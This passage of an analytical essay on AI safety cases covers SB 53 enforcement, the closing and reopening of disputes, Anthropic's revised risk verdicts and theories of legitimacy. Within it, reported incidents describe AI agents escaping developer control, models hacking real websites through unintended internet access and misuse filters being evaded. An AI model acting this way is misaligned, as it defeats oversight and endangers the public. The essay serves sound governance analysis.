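The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling seems to have followed. The Midas Project had no right to a ruling, because SB 53 contains no procedure for making the Attorney General answer a complaint.

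If the case had gone to court, the judge would first have had to interpret the framework. If the framework required the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, OpenAI would probably have lost, even if the company had misread its own document in good faith. If the framework required them only for autonomous models, the result would have depended on the indirect tests, and the Attorney General would normally have had to prove the breach.

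OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high level for cybersecurity but applied the associated safeguards anyway. It had no definitive measure of autonomy either, yet it did not apply the safeguards in dispute. OpenAI could reply that its indirect tests gave it positive grounds for thinking the model lacked autonomy. A reviewer of a safety case would want to examine those tests, but a court might never consider them if the wording settled the matter.

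### Missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the framework promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

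OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices met particular legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

Anyone can check this allegation by reading the published documents. If OpenAI never assessed loss of control, it seems to have broken its framework. If it made the assessment privately, it should have summarised the results in its transparency reports. Its best defence would be to show that it published an equivalent assessment under another name.

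### Lawsuits under other laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws can offer broader remedies than SB 53, whose enforcement section provides only for money penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

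Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, even an official who can legally demand evidence may struggle to get it.

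Four nonprofits have also gone to court, seeking an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs under this law cannot collect civil penalties, and they must have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. Such a loss is difficult to show for people whose only complaint is that a company has exposed them to danger.

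A plaintiff who passed it might seek a court order over a breach of SB 53, because California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the Act does not expressly forbid such an order. A court would have to decide whether private groups can enforce the Act indirectly like this.

### California and the EU compared

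| | California, under SB 53 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone can write to the Attorney General or report an incident, and some employees have special protection | Businesses that build on the model have a formal channel, the scientific panel can issue alerts, and people connected to the developer through work can report breaches |
| Who decides | A court, if the Attorney General sues | The European Commission |
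| What is decided | Whether the developer made the required disclosures, avoided misleading statements and followed its framework | Whether the developer met its legal duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risk, and what it must change |
| Who may appeal | The Attorney General or the developer | The developer, in the EU courts |

In California, unlike in the EU, the body that accuses a developer does not also judge the case. But a California court can rule only on a case the Attorney General chooses to bring, and under SB 53 it would judge whether the developer had been honest and kept its commitments. The European Commission, by contrast, can order better safeguards even if the developer has kept every commitment.

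### Pressure to change the law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the agencies were to consider mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Two other California laws create a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and, from 2029, a compulsory register of people who audit AI, but neither requires developers to be audited.

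New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, fills part of the gap in supervision. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

Federal law could also displace SB 53, which includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. If the task force succeeded against SB 53, developers could still publish frameworks voluntarily, but California could no longer use the Act to penalise them for breaking one.

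## How disputes close and when they reopen

A court could end the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers without anyone learning whether GPT-6 Astra is safe. A dispute is closed when it ends for practical purposes, whether or not the parties agree. Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, points out that the ordinary word "closure" covers both endings that reach the truth and endings that don't. This matters for safety cases because a developer may treat a closed question as an answered one.

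Beauchamp's chapter appears in Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific controversies*, a collection of studies of how such disputes end. In the same collection, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguishes three endings, which are summarised in Vallverdú's *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (2005). A dispute is resolved when evidence and argument settle it. It reaches "closure", in McMullin's narrower sense, when it ends for other reasons, such as a new law. It is abandoned when people stop arguing, sometimes because they have died, as the rival anatomists Cajal and Golgi did. The broader sense of "closure" covers all three endings and is more convenient for safety cases because a developer can go ahead after any of them.

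### Five kinds of closure

Beauchamp's list is more detailed. Each kind could end a dispute over the virology model that scored 30 per cent against a threshold of 50:

- **Sound argument:** one side produces an argument that settles the question. The evaluator suspects that the model recognised the test, so the developer runs one that the model cannot recognise. The score is still 30 per cent, and the evaluator withdraws the objection.
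- **Consensus:** enough of the people involved agree that the existing results are good enough, though nobody has a decisive argument. After several teams have tested the model and found nothing alarming, virologists stop asking for more tests.
- **Procedure:** everyone follows a process laid down beforehand, and the dispute ends when the process does. An adjudicator holds a hearing and rules for the developer.
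- **Natural death:** people lose interest or move on to something else. The developer releases a stronger model and the critics turn to that one, although the old model is still on sale.
- **Negotiation:** the parties make a deal that suits them. The developer adds filters, and the government institute drops its objection.

Only a sound argument directly supports the claim that the model is safe. Consensus is some evidence for that claim if the people who agree reached their views independently. A deal over filters may make the model safer, but the parties can reach one without agreeing on how dangerous the model was.

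Vallverdú adds mimetic closure, in which one body adopts another's conclusion without checking it. In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration banned the sweetener cyclamate. Within 72 hours, Swedish and Finnish authorities were preparing to do the same without having run their own tests. A small country might sensibly rely on the UK AI Security Institute, since it could hardly test frontier models itself. But if ten governments copy the institute, their agreement adds no evidence, and all ten should review their decisions if the institute changes its conclusion.

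People may also disagree about which kind of closure has taken place. From the 1970s, the chemist Linus Pauling claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could control cancer. Martin and Richards (1995) describe two competing accounts of how the dispute closed. In the orthodox account, two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic refuted Pauling. In the other, the clinic's researchers designed the trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and the medical establishment closed the dispute by denying Pauling a platform and blocking further trials.

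A developer and its critics could interpret a favourable test differently. The best way to choose between their interpretations is to ask whether the test addressed the critics' objection. If the critics said the model needed web search to show its full ability, repeatedly testing it without web search does not resolve the dispute.

### The argument for finality

People who want decisions to stay closed can argue as follows:

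1. Hospitals, businesses and developers make plans that depend on a model staying available.
2. They can do this only if a decision to release it normally stands.
3. Reviewers who re-examine old decisions have less time for new models.
4. Most late objections would not change the decision.
5. So a decision should stand unless a late objection passes a stricter test than an early one would have to.

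Experience with nuclear licensing gives the third and fourth premises some support. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's commentary, criticizes long litigation over issues that it says had little material effect on health, safety or the environment. Newsroom America reports that, under a rule the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, announced in October, each hearing notice must now give a date by which the agency intends to finish.

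Finality also protects a decision from people who want to reopen it for convenience. Vallverdú's main example is the sweetener saccharin, which European governments banned partly to protect their revenue from sugar. When sugar became scarce in the First World War, they allowed saccharin again, although it had not become safer. They banned it between the wars and allowed it again in the Second World War, when sugar was also scarce. A government that wanted a powerful model for its own use might similarly accept a safety case it had rejected. Requiring new evidence to reopen a decision would make this harder.

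The fourth premise is the weakest. Reactors change slowly, so a late objection often concerns something reviewers could have considered the first time, whereas a late objection to an AI model may concern a tool that did not exist when reviewers approved the model. The first two premises support keeping a model available more than they support refusing to review it again, since a hospital can keep using a model while reviewers examine a new objection.

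### The argument for permanent openness

The opposite argument starts from what a safety case is for:

1. A safety case justifies a release only while nobody has an unanswered defeater for it.
2. Somebody may discover a defeater at any time.
3. A defeater does just as much damage to the argument if it arrives late.
4. So any defeater should reopen the decision, whenever it arrives.

The premises are hard to deny, but they concern real defeaters, and the objections reviewers receive may not be real defeaters. If a developer's rivals sent in a thousand flimsy objections a week, reviewers who had to reopen the case for each of them would probably miss a sound one. The argument does show that a real defeater should count no matter when it is raised, so it supports keeping a channel open for new objections and screening them quickly, but not holding a full hearing on each.

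Both sides could accept a procedure that makes it easy to have an objection examined and harder to have a model withdrawn. Reviewers would look again if someone raised a specific, plausible defeater. They would suspend the release only if the defeater survived a first check or the possible harm was too serious to risk waiting. The developer of a rejected model should have a similar chance to present new evidence, although delay is safer in that case because an unreleased model does no harm to the public.

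### The American test for reopening a record

US nuclear law has a precise rule for late evidence, 10 CFR 2.326, which eCFR's *Motions to reopen* (2004) reproduces as it stood in July 2026. Once the hearing record has closed, anyone who asks the presiding officer to consider more evidence must satisfy three conditions:

- The request is timely, although the presiding officer may consider an "exceptionally grave issue" even if it comes late.
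- It addresses a significant safety or environmental issue.
- It demonstrates that the evidence would probably have led to a materially different result if the presiding officer had considered it at the start.

A request to reopen a dispute must include sworn statements from experts or people who know the facts, and must address each condition separately. If it relies on a confidential informant, the requester must name the informant to the presiding officer and ask for an order protecting the informant. A request that raises a subject nobody had disputed before must also pass the usual test for late contentions.

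Suppose an adjudicator has approved the virology model, and a researcher then finds transcripts in which the model solved 11 of 20 problems with web search. The researcher asks within days to reopen the dispute, and help with growing a dangerous virus is plainly a significant safety issue, so the request meets the first two conditions.

The third condition is harder to apply. If the researcher had no prior idea of the model's true success rate, these results would make it about two-thirds likely that the rate is above the 50 per cent threshold. Whether that would have changed the outcome of the original dispute depends on who had the burden of proof.

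Two changes would make the rule suit AI better. The first is to ask an outsider only for evidence that, if sound, would leave a step of the safety case unsupported. This would be fairer because an outsider often cannot demonstrate a different result without tests that only the developer or an institute can run. The adjudicator could then order those tests. The second is to define the exception for exceptionally grave issues more tightly. Nearly every frontier AI safety case concerns a possible catastrophe, so challengers could use the exception to avoid the time limit almost every time. The NRC's treatment of informants is worth copying more directly, since it would let an adjudicator check an employee's account without revealing the employee's name to colleagues.

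### Asking the EU to think again

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act deals with a narrower question, whether a model should still be classified as having systemic risk. The developer may ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but must wait at least six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

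This rule limits how often a developer can ask, whereas the American rule mainly limits what a late request can be about. A waiting period does little harm here, because the developer just keeps taking precautions that may no longer be necessary. But it would be a bad rule for challenges to a release, because the public could be exposed for six months to a danger somebody had already identified.

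Article 52 gives only the developer the right to ask for this reassessment. An outsider who thinks the Commission was wrong to lift a designation has no matching right, though the scientific panel could issue an alert.

### Why closure does not last

A safety case covers a system in a stated context of use, and that context keeps changing after release. The developer adds web search or a longer memory, users share better prompts, and other companies build the model into agents that can order supplies or run code. Even if the model itself is unchanged, the reviewers did not approve this combination of model, tools and users.

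Saccharin caused a similar confusion. Vallverdú reports that it could contain up to 31 impurities when made by one method and 23 when made by another, and scientists later blamed one of these impurities for cancer. Many experiments did not record which method had produced the saccharin, so a result from one laboratory might not apply to what people were eating, just as a virology score measured without web search might not apply to a product that includes it.

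A safety case can also fail because of changes outside the developer's own model. If a developer argues that its model adds little to existing dangers because comparable models are available, the argument no longer holds once other companies withdraw those models. Doubts can also spread from one product to another. Vallverdú gives the cyclamate ban as one reason for the American review of saccharin in 1977, and trouble with one company's model may likewise be a reason to re-examine another's.

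### Expiry dates and indicators

An expiry date is the simplest way to keep a decision from remaining in force after its evidence is outdated. The inability argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched would in effect expire after a year, even if nobody had objected. An expiry date removes the need for a challenger, which is useful when outsiders lack the information to raise a good objection.

An expiry date based on expected progress is partly a guess. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. Its policy had also required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale between tests. The company found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with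 confidence.

A developer can supplement the date with monitored indicators, measurements that reopen the case if they pass a stated level. For the virology model, the developer might repeat the test whenever it adds a tool and reopen the case if the score rises above 40 per cent. It might also reopen the case if successful attempts to get round the filters suddenly increase.

A dynamic safety case links each claim to the measurements that support it, so a change in a measurement shows which claims need another look. If the filters start to miss dangerous questions more often, the developer can see immediately that the claim about filters is in doubt, along with every conclusion that depends on it. Reviewers could then examine that part without reviewing the whole case again.

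A dynamic safety case responds only to what its makers chose to measure. Someone must also decide who receives its warnings and what they must do about them. If an indicator alerts only the team responsible for the next release, that team decides whether to delay its own work.

### How Anthropic reopened its own verdicts

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July, changed two of the company's earlier verdicts, one of them on the risk from misalignment. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 report also rated it very low. Anthropic later judged the risk from its model Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to low.

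SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents hacked real websites. He writes that Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

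Mowshowitz uses the delay as a defeater. Anthropic argues in part that its monitoring would probably catch a model doing serious harm, and he asks why anyone should believe this when the company had missed these incidents. This is a strong objection to a claim that monitoring works quickly, but a weaker one to a claim that Anthropic would eventually notice persistent bad behaviour across many runs, since the incidents were few and the company did find them. Mowshowitz accepts the new rating, although he doubts several of the arguments for it.

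The other change concerned chemical and biological weapons of known types. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. This traffic came from the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with checks too weak to stop the attackers Anthropic was worried about. The company acknowledged that one of its vendors could probably have hired such an attacker.

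The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could discover the problem without going back to the raw transcripts. The February verdict was therefore already too favourable when Anthropic published it, and the August report revised it retroactively. The defeater had existed all along, and only someone inside Anthropic could have found it. The misalignment rating, by contrast, changed because new incidents made the company less certain.

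To check for misuse, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and staff had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, which left 62. According to a news summary on the trading platform Webull, the company fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

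How reassuring this is depends on how many dangerous conversations the model missed. An attacker could have split a project into innocent-looking questions, and a search of the questions alone might not reveal what the answers added up to. Anthropic could estimate the miss rate from its own exercises. If testers deliberately asked dangerous questions in 500 conversations, for example, and the model flagged only 250, it probably missed other dangerous conversations too. The estimated miss rate would be too low if real attackers hid their intentions better than the testers did.

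A dynamic safety case might have exposed the fault much sooner, but only with the right indicator. The count of blocked questions would have been zero for the contractor platforms, which could easily be mistaken for good news. A count of exchanges examined, set beside the total, would have shown that the filters had examined none of the millions of exchanges on those platforms. Engineers could also send a harmless test question through each platform every day and check that the filters blocked it.

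Neither revision seems to have led Anthropic to withdraw a released model. The filter fault affected contractor traffic. Restoring the filters fixed it from April onwards but could not undo the answers contractors had already received. The higher misalignment rating had no automatic consequence because Anthropic still considered the risk low. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report, but Mowshowitz noted in his commentary that it had not. In both cases, Anthropic reopened the question, gathered the evidence and decided what to do.

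The developer deserves credit for publishing errors that nobody outside could have found. But this practice lasts only as long as a company is willing to embarrass itself, and readers cannot tell which questions it has not reopened. A developer could also commit in advance to specific responses if a rating rises, such as limiting a model's access to certain tools until an outside reviewer has examined the new evidence.

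A single-word rating can also hide a drop in confidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was noticeably less confident in that rating, because the models had outgrown its best tests. METR later thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the relevant threshold.

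### Closing a dispute by changing the question

Vallverdú takes one more kind of closure from Wiebe Bijker, who studies how technologies develop: people can end a dispute by redefining the problem. This is sometimes right, because the original question may have been badly framed. It is more suspicious when a developer redefines a danger threshold as its models approach it, because the developer can then say its models haven't crossed the threshold when they may have crossed it as originally defined.

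Anthropic's own record of changes to its policy contains several possible examples:

| Date | What changed | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insider; before, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state | A minor revision |
| April 2026 | The threshold for AI research now clearly meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
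| May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | It better tracks the danger that concerns the company |

Critics have reason to be concerned about the timing. Anthropic made the 2025 change in the same month it first deployed models with its new biological safeguards. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its then-current threshold for AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. In the April clarification, Anthropic also chose the reading that is probably harder to reach, because a shortage of computing power could keep overall progress from doubling even if researchers became twice as productive.

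Mowshowitz thinks the new definition for AI research is acceptable, if harder to follow. He is more worried about the one for novel weapons, which now asks whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but fears that the company will overlook others. He also complains more broadly that developers no longer treat thresholds as promises. He expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. Thresholds were originally meant to commit a company in advance to a particular response, which is pointless if the company can revise a threshold when it is about to be met.

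Developers can reasonably reply that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone had seen models with these abilities, and that some of the wording turned out to measure the wrong thing. Keeping a bad threshold would waste effort on harmless models and might miss dangerous ones. Anthropic calls its policy a living document, logs the changes and publishes marked-up versions, so critics can at least see what it altered. In 2025 it also committed to reconsidering its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. Mowshowitz partly agrees with the developers, arguing that companies would never dare to write a strict rule if they could never relax it. But he wants a much higher bar for relaxing a rule when a particular model is about to break it.

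The dates alone cannot show whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenient result, because both are most likely when a model comes close to a threshold. That is when people first examine the wording carefully and when it starts to cost money. It would be more useful for a developer that changes a threshold to assess its current models under both the old and new wording and publish both results. If the results agree, the change has not closed any dispute. If they differ, the developer has to explain why the old wording gave the wrong result for a specific model, and critics can check that explanation.

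A developer could also apply a stricter threshold immediately but a looser one only to models it has not yet begun to test. This rule would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but it would prevent the developer from relaxing the standard for a model after seeing that model's test results.

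## What makes a decision to accept legitimate

Even if a developer applies its thresholds honestly, people can object that nobody gave it the right to set them. This objection is about legitimacy, which means that even people who disagree with a decision have reason to respect it.

"Legitimate" has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber called a government legitimate if the people under it believed in its authority. Philosophers more often mean that there are good reasons to respect a decision, regardless of how many people do. A dishonest reviewer that the public trusts could be legitimate only in Weber's sense, while a new regulator could deserve respect before the public knows about it.

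### Whom the public trusts

Opinion polls give some evidence about legitimacy in Weber's sense, and AI companies do badly in them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults, found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3 per cent had a lot. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults with a margin of error of 2.8 points, 9.1 per cent thought the rules AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the biggest firms.

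People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily trust politicians. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe an October poll in which about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party would handle it better than the other. Many Americans seem to want the government to do this job but do not much like the people who would do it now, which is a reason to give an AI regulator some independence from ministers or the president.

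The demand for rules crosses party lines. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an online survey of 5,154 adults, in which 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. These figures are less reliable as national estimates than they would be if the researchers had drawn a random sample of the same size.

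These results concern companies and rules in general. Researchers could test whether a fair procedure makes people accept a decision they dislike by randomly assigning them to hear that the developer, a regulator or a citizens' panel had approved the same model, then comparing their reactions.

### Four theories of legitimacy

A decision-maker can have everyone's trust without deserving it, and philosophers disagree about what makes a decision-maker deserve trust. A decision has procedural legitimacy if it deserves respect because of how it was made, and epistemic legitimacy if it deserves respect because the procedure used tends to produce correct answers.

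The political philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by how they relate to right answers:

- In a perfect procedure, there is a right answer and the procedure guarantees it. If two people want equal shares of a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose.
- In an imperfect procedure, there is a right answer but nothing guarantees it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a careful jury makes mistakes.
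- In a pure procedure, there is no right answer apart from the procedure. Whoever wins a fair lottery is the rightful winner.

Reviewing a safety case is mostly an imperfect procedure. Whether the virology model discussed earlier can help a novice grow a dangerous virus doesn't depend on what the reviewers conclude. A pure procedure might suit a smaller decision, such as which of 200 equally suitable laboratories get the model first.

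Pure proceduralists hold that a political decision, like the result of a lottery, is legitimate if a fair procedure produced it, whatever the decision's quality. Their main argument is that people disagree deeply about which outcomes are good, so the most they can share is a fair way to settle the disagreement.

According to a correctness theory, a decision is legitimate only if it is right by some standard independent of the procedure. The philosopher David Estlund attributes this view to Rousseau, who thought that a properly conducted vote reveals what is common to the wills of all citizens, so voters in the minority should conclude that they were mistaken. Estlund thinks this is too much to expect of them, because people can obey a law without giving up their judgement that it is wrong.

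Estlund's own theory, epistemic proceduralism, lies between these two. Estlund argues in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority* (1997) that a legitimate decision comes from a procedure that is fair and does better than chance at finding the right answer. The procedure must also be the most accurate one available, and all reasonable citizens must be able to accept that it is. A decision made this way can be legitimate even when it is wrong.

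*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) uses the jury as a model. After a proper trial, a jailer should not free a convict whom the jailer privately thinks innocent, and the neighbours should not punish someone the jury has acquitted. Within limits, these duties hold even if the jury was mistaken. They would not hold if juries decided at random.

Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, objects that Estlund's theory undervalues disagreement. If there is a correct answer for the procedure to find, lasting dissent looks like somebody's error, whereas Fabienne Peter thinks it often helps people understand a problem. Peter's theory therefore drops the independent standard and requires the process to be fair both politically and in how it handles knowledge. For the second kind of fairness, Peter suggests four conditions from the philosopher of science Helen Longino:

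- There are recognised public places for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Critics and the people they criticise respond to each other.
- Everyone can see the standards by which people judge a claim, and can question those too.
- Wealth or power does not make anyone's opinion count as better informed.

### Three ways to release a safe model

Suppose the virology model is in fact safe, and its release could be approved in any of three ways. A secret assessor who is always right about AI safety could approve it without giving reasons. A regulator could toss a fair coin that lands in favour of release. Or a captured reviewer, who depends on the developer's money, could approve it as they approve everything the developer submits.

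| Theory | Secret assessor | Coin toss | Captured reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure proceduralism | Not legitimate: nobody else had a say | Legitimate, if fairness only means equal chances | Not legitimate: the process favoured the developer |
| Correctness theory | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Epistemic proceduralism | Not legitimate: the public cannot tell that the assessor is reliable | Not legitimate: it is no better than chance | Not legitimate: the reviewer would have approved a dangerous model |
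| Peter's theory | Not legitimate: nobody could criticise the reasoning | Not legitimate: nobody learned anything | Not legitimate: criticism could not have changed the result |

A correctness theorist has to approve of all three decisions because the model is safe. This view has some merit, since people at risk care more about whether a model will harm them than about how the decision was made. But they have to decide whether to respect a release before they know how it turns out. The theory also treats a careful review that missed a hidden flaw as no more legitimate than a corrupt one that missed the same flaw.

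Estlund objects to pure proceduralism that, if fairness is all that matters, a country could toss coins instead of paying for elections. Some pure proceduralists answer that democracy is fair in a special way because it publicly treats people as equals, whereas a coin toss is fair only in that it ignores everyone equally. Peter adds that public debate, unlike a coin toss, changes what people want and which options they consider.

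Estlund gives them a harder case, in which everyone debates first and then a coin toss decides among the options that still have support. People would learn as much from this debate as from one before a vote. Peter could answer that criticism has no influence on the result when a coin decides it, contrary to Longino's second condition. But if better arguments should have more influence, something must make them better, and Estlund argues that this brings back a standard independent of the procedure.

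Estlund is right about the factual claims in a safety case, because fair discussion can't make a model harmless. Peter's theory is more plausible for how much risk is tolerable, where people rank safety and benefit differently and there may be no single right answer. Longino's conditions are useful either way, because reviewers who ignore criticism are likely to miss defeaters.

The secret assessor would be harder to reject if they had a public record of 500 correct predictions. Reasonable people might then trust the assessor on the facts but still refuse to let the assessor decide how much danger they should live with, which is a moral question. They also could not tell if the assessor's judgement began to fail, because they would have no reasons to examine.

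A review procedure should count as better than chance only if it is more likely to approve a safe model than a dangerous one. If nine models in ten are safe, a captured reviewer who approves everything is right 90 per cent of the time, while a coin flip is right only half the time, but the reviewer's approval doesn't help identify which models are dangerous.

Estlund's theory also fits the difference between accepting a safety case and believing it. A critic can respect a properly reviewed release while still thinking it a mistake, publishing objections and asking for the case to be reopened. But the critic should not sabotage the model, much as neighbours should not punish someone a jury acquitted. The analogy is imperfect because Estlund is explaining why people should obey laws, whereas a release exposes people to a risk without requiring them to do anything. They may have a stronger complaint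 about a bad decision when they cannot avoid its effects.

### Should the people who know best decide?

None of the theories except the correctness theory lets someone decide merely because they are right. Yet AI safety is a technical subject with a great deal at stake, so there is an obvious argument for leaving it to experts:

1. Releasing a dangerous model could kill many people.
2. Some people are much better than others at judging whether a model is dangerous.
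3. If those people decided, fewer dangerous models would be released.
4. So those people should decide.

The Rutgers survey gives the second premise some support. Although 59 per cent of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works, the average respondent judged only 48 per cent of 12 statements about it correctly, about the score expected from guessing. Estlund warns against concluding from such quizzes that voters cannot make good decisions, since parents also do poorly on questions about raising children. But few voters have tested a frontier model, so most lack the direct knowledge that parents have of their own children.

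Estlund accepts that some people know better but denies that this gives them authority over others. He calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. The public has not given AI developers anything like this consent.

Experts also cannot just point to their expertise, because reasonable people may doubt that they have it. Estlund does not let every objection block a decision, and he gives no weight to those of people who merely want to dominate others. But a person can reasonably distrust an expert whom the developer pays. A list of qualifications would not settle who counts as an expert, since virologists, safety engineers and machine-learning researchers could each defend a different list.

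The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a better argument for the authority of experts. He holds that an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by using their own judgement. A developer that wants to avoid causing a pandemic might do this more reliably by obeying a competent regulator. Critics object that Raz confuses knowing what to do with having the right to rule. He replies that they have shown only that knowledge is not enough for authority, not that it is unnecessary. Raz's argument gives little support to a developer that wants to decide alone, unless its judgement is more reliable than an independent regulator's.

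Defenders of expert rule can reply that consent is not essential when millions of lives are at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on legitimacy, Ross Mittiga and Peter have asked whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust enough, and the democratic process is failing to act. Climate change and pandemics are the usual examples.

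A frontier model might meet the first condition, and critics of slow legislation would say that it meets the third. The second is harder to meet, because in most of the disputes described so far, competent people disagreed about what the evidence showed. Peter thinks arguments from superior knowledge often fail because the available knowledge does not single out one decision.

The argument from catastrophe also supports stopping a release much more strongly than permitting one. A stranger may pull someone out of the path of a car without asking, but may not drive at them because they have privately calculated that the car will miss. An expert body with emergency powers to halt a model would therefore be easier to justify than one with the power to release a model over public opposition.

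Estlund's theory may even allow for such a body. He argues that an authority can be legitimate without anyone's actual consent if refusing consent would be wrong. He thinks it would be wrong, for example, to reject a decent jury system in a country that had no courts. It might also be wrong to reject an emergency safety board with a good public record if the threat were serious and nothing else could stop it. A less controversial solution is for an elected legislature to create an expert regulator. The legislature would give the regulator power because of its knowledge, but through a law that voters can change.

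### What several reviewers add

If accuracy matters to legitimacy, adding reviewers seems an easy way to make decisions more accurate. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem, which applies to questions with two possible answers. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and members err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

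If five reviewers judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be right about 84 per cent of the time. That figure is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (31 per cent), exactly four are right (36 per cent) and all five are right (17 per cent).

Reviewers rarely make their mistakes independently. Five people who never speak to each other will still reach the same wrong conclusion if they read the same misleading test results. A larger panel is better at interpreting shared evidence, but *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that the chance of a correct majority can never exceed the chance that the evidence points the right way.

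To see how much difference this makes, suppose the developer's evidence points the right way 75 per cent of the time and each reviewer interprets it correctly 90 per cent of the time. A single reviewer is still right 70 per cent of the time, usually by reading good evidence correctly and occasionally by misreading bad evidence (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). The gain from adding reviewers almost vanishes:

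| Number of reviewers | Majority right, each with independent evidence | Majority right, all using the developer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
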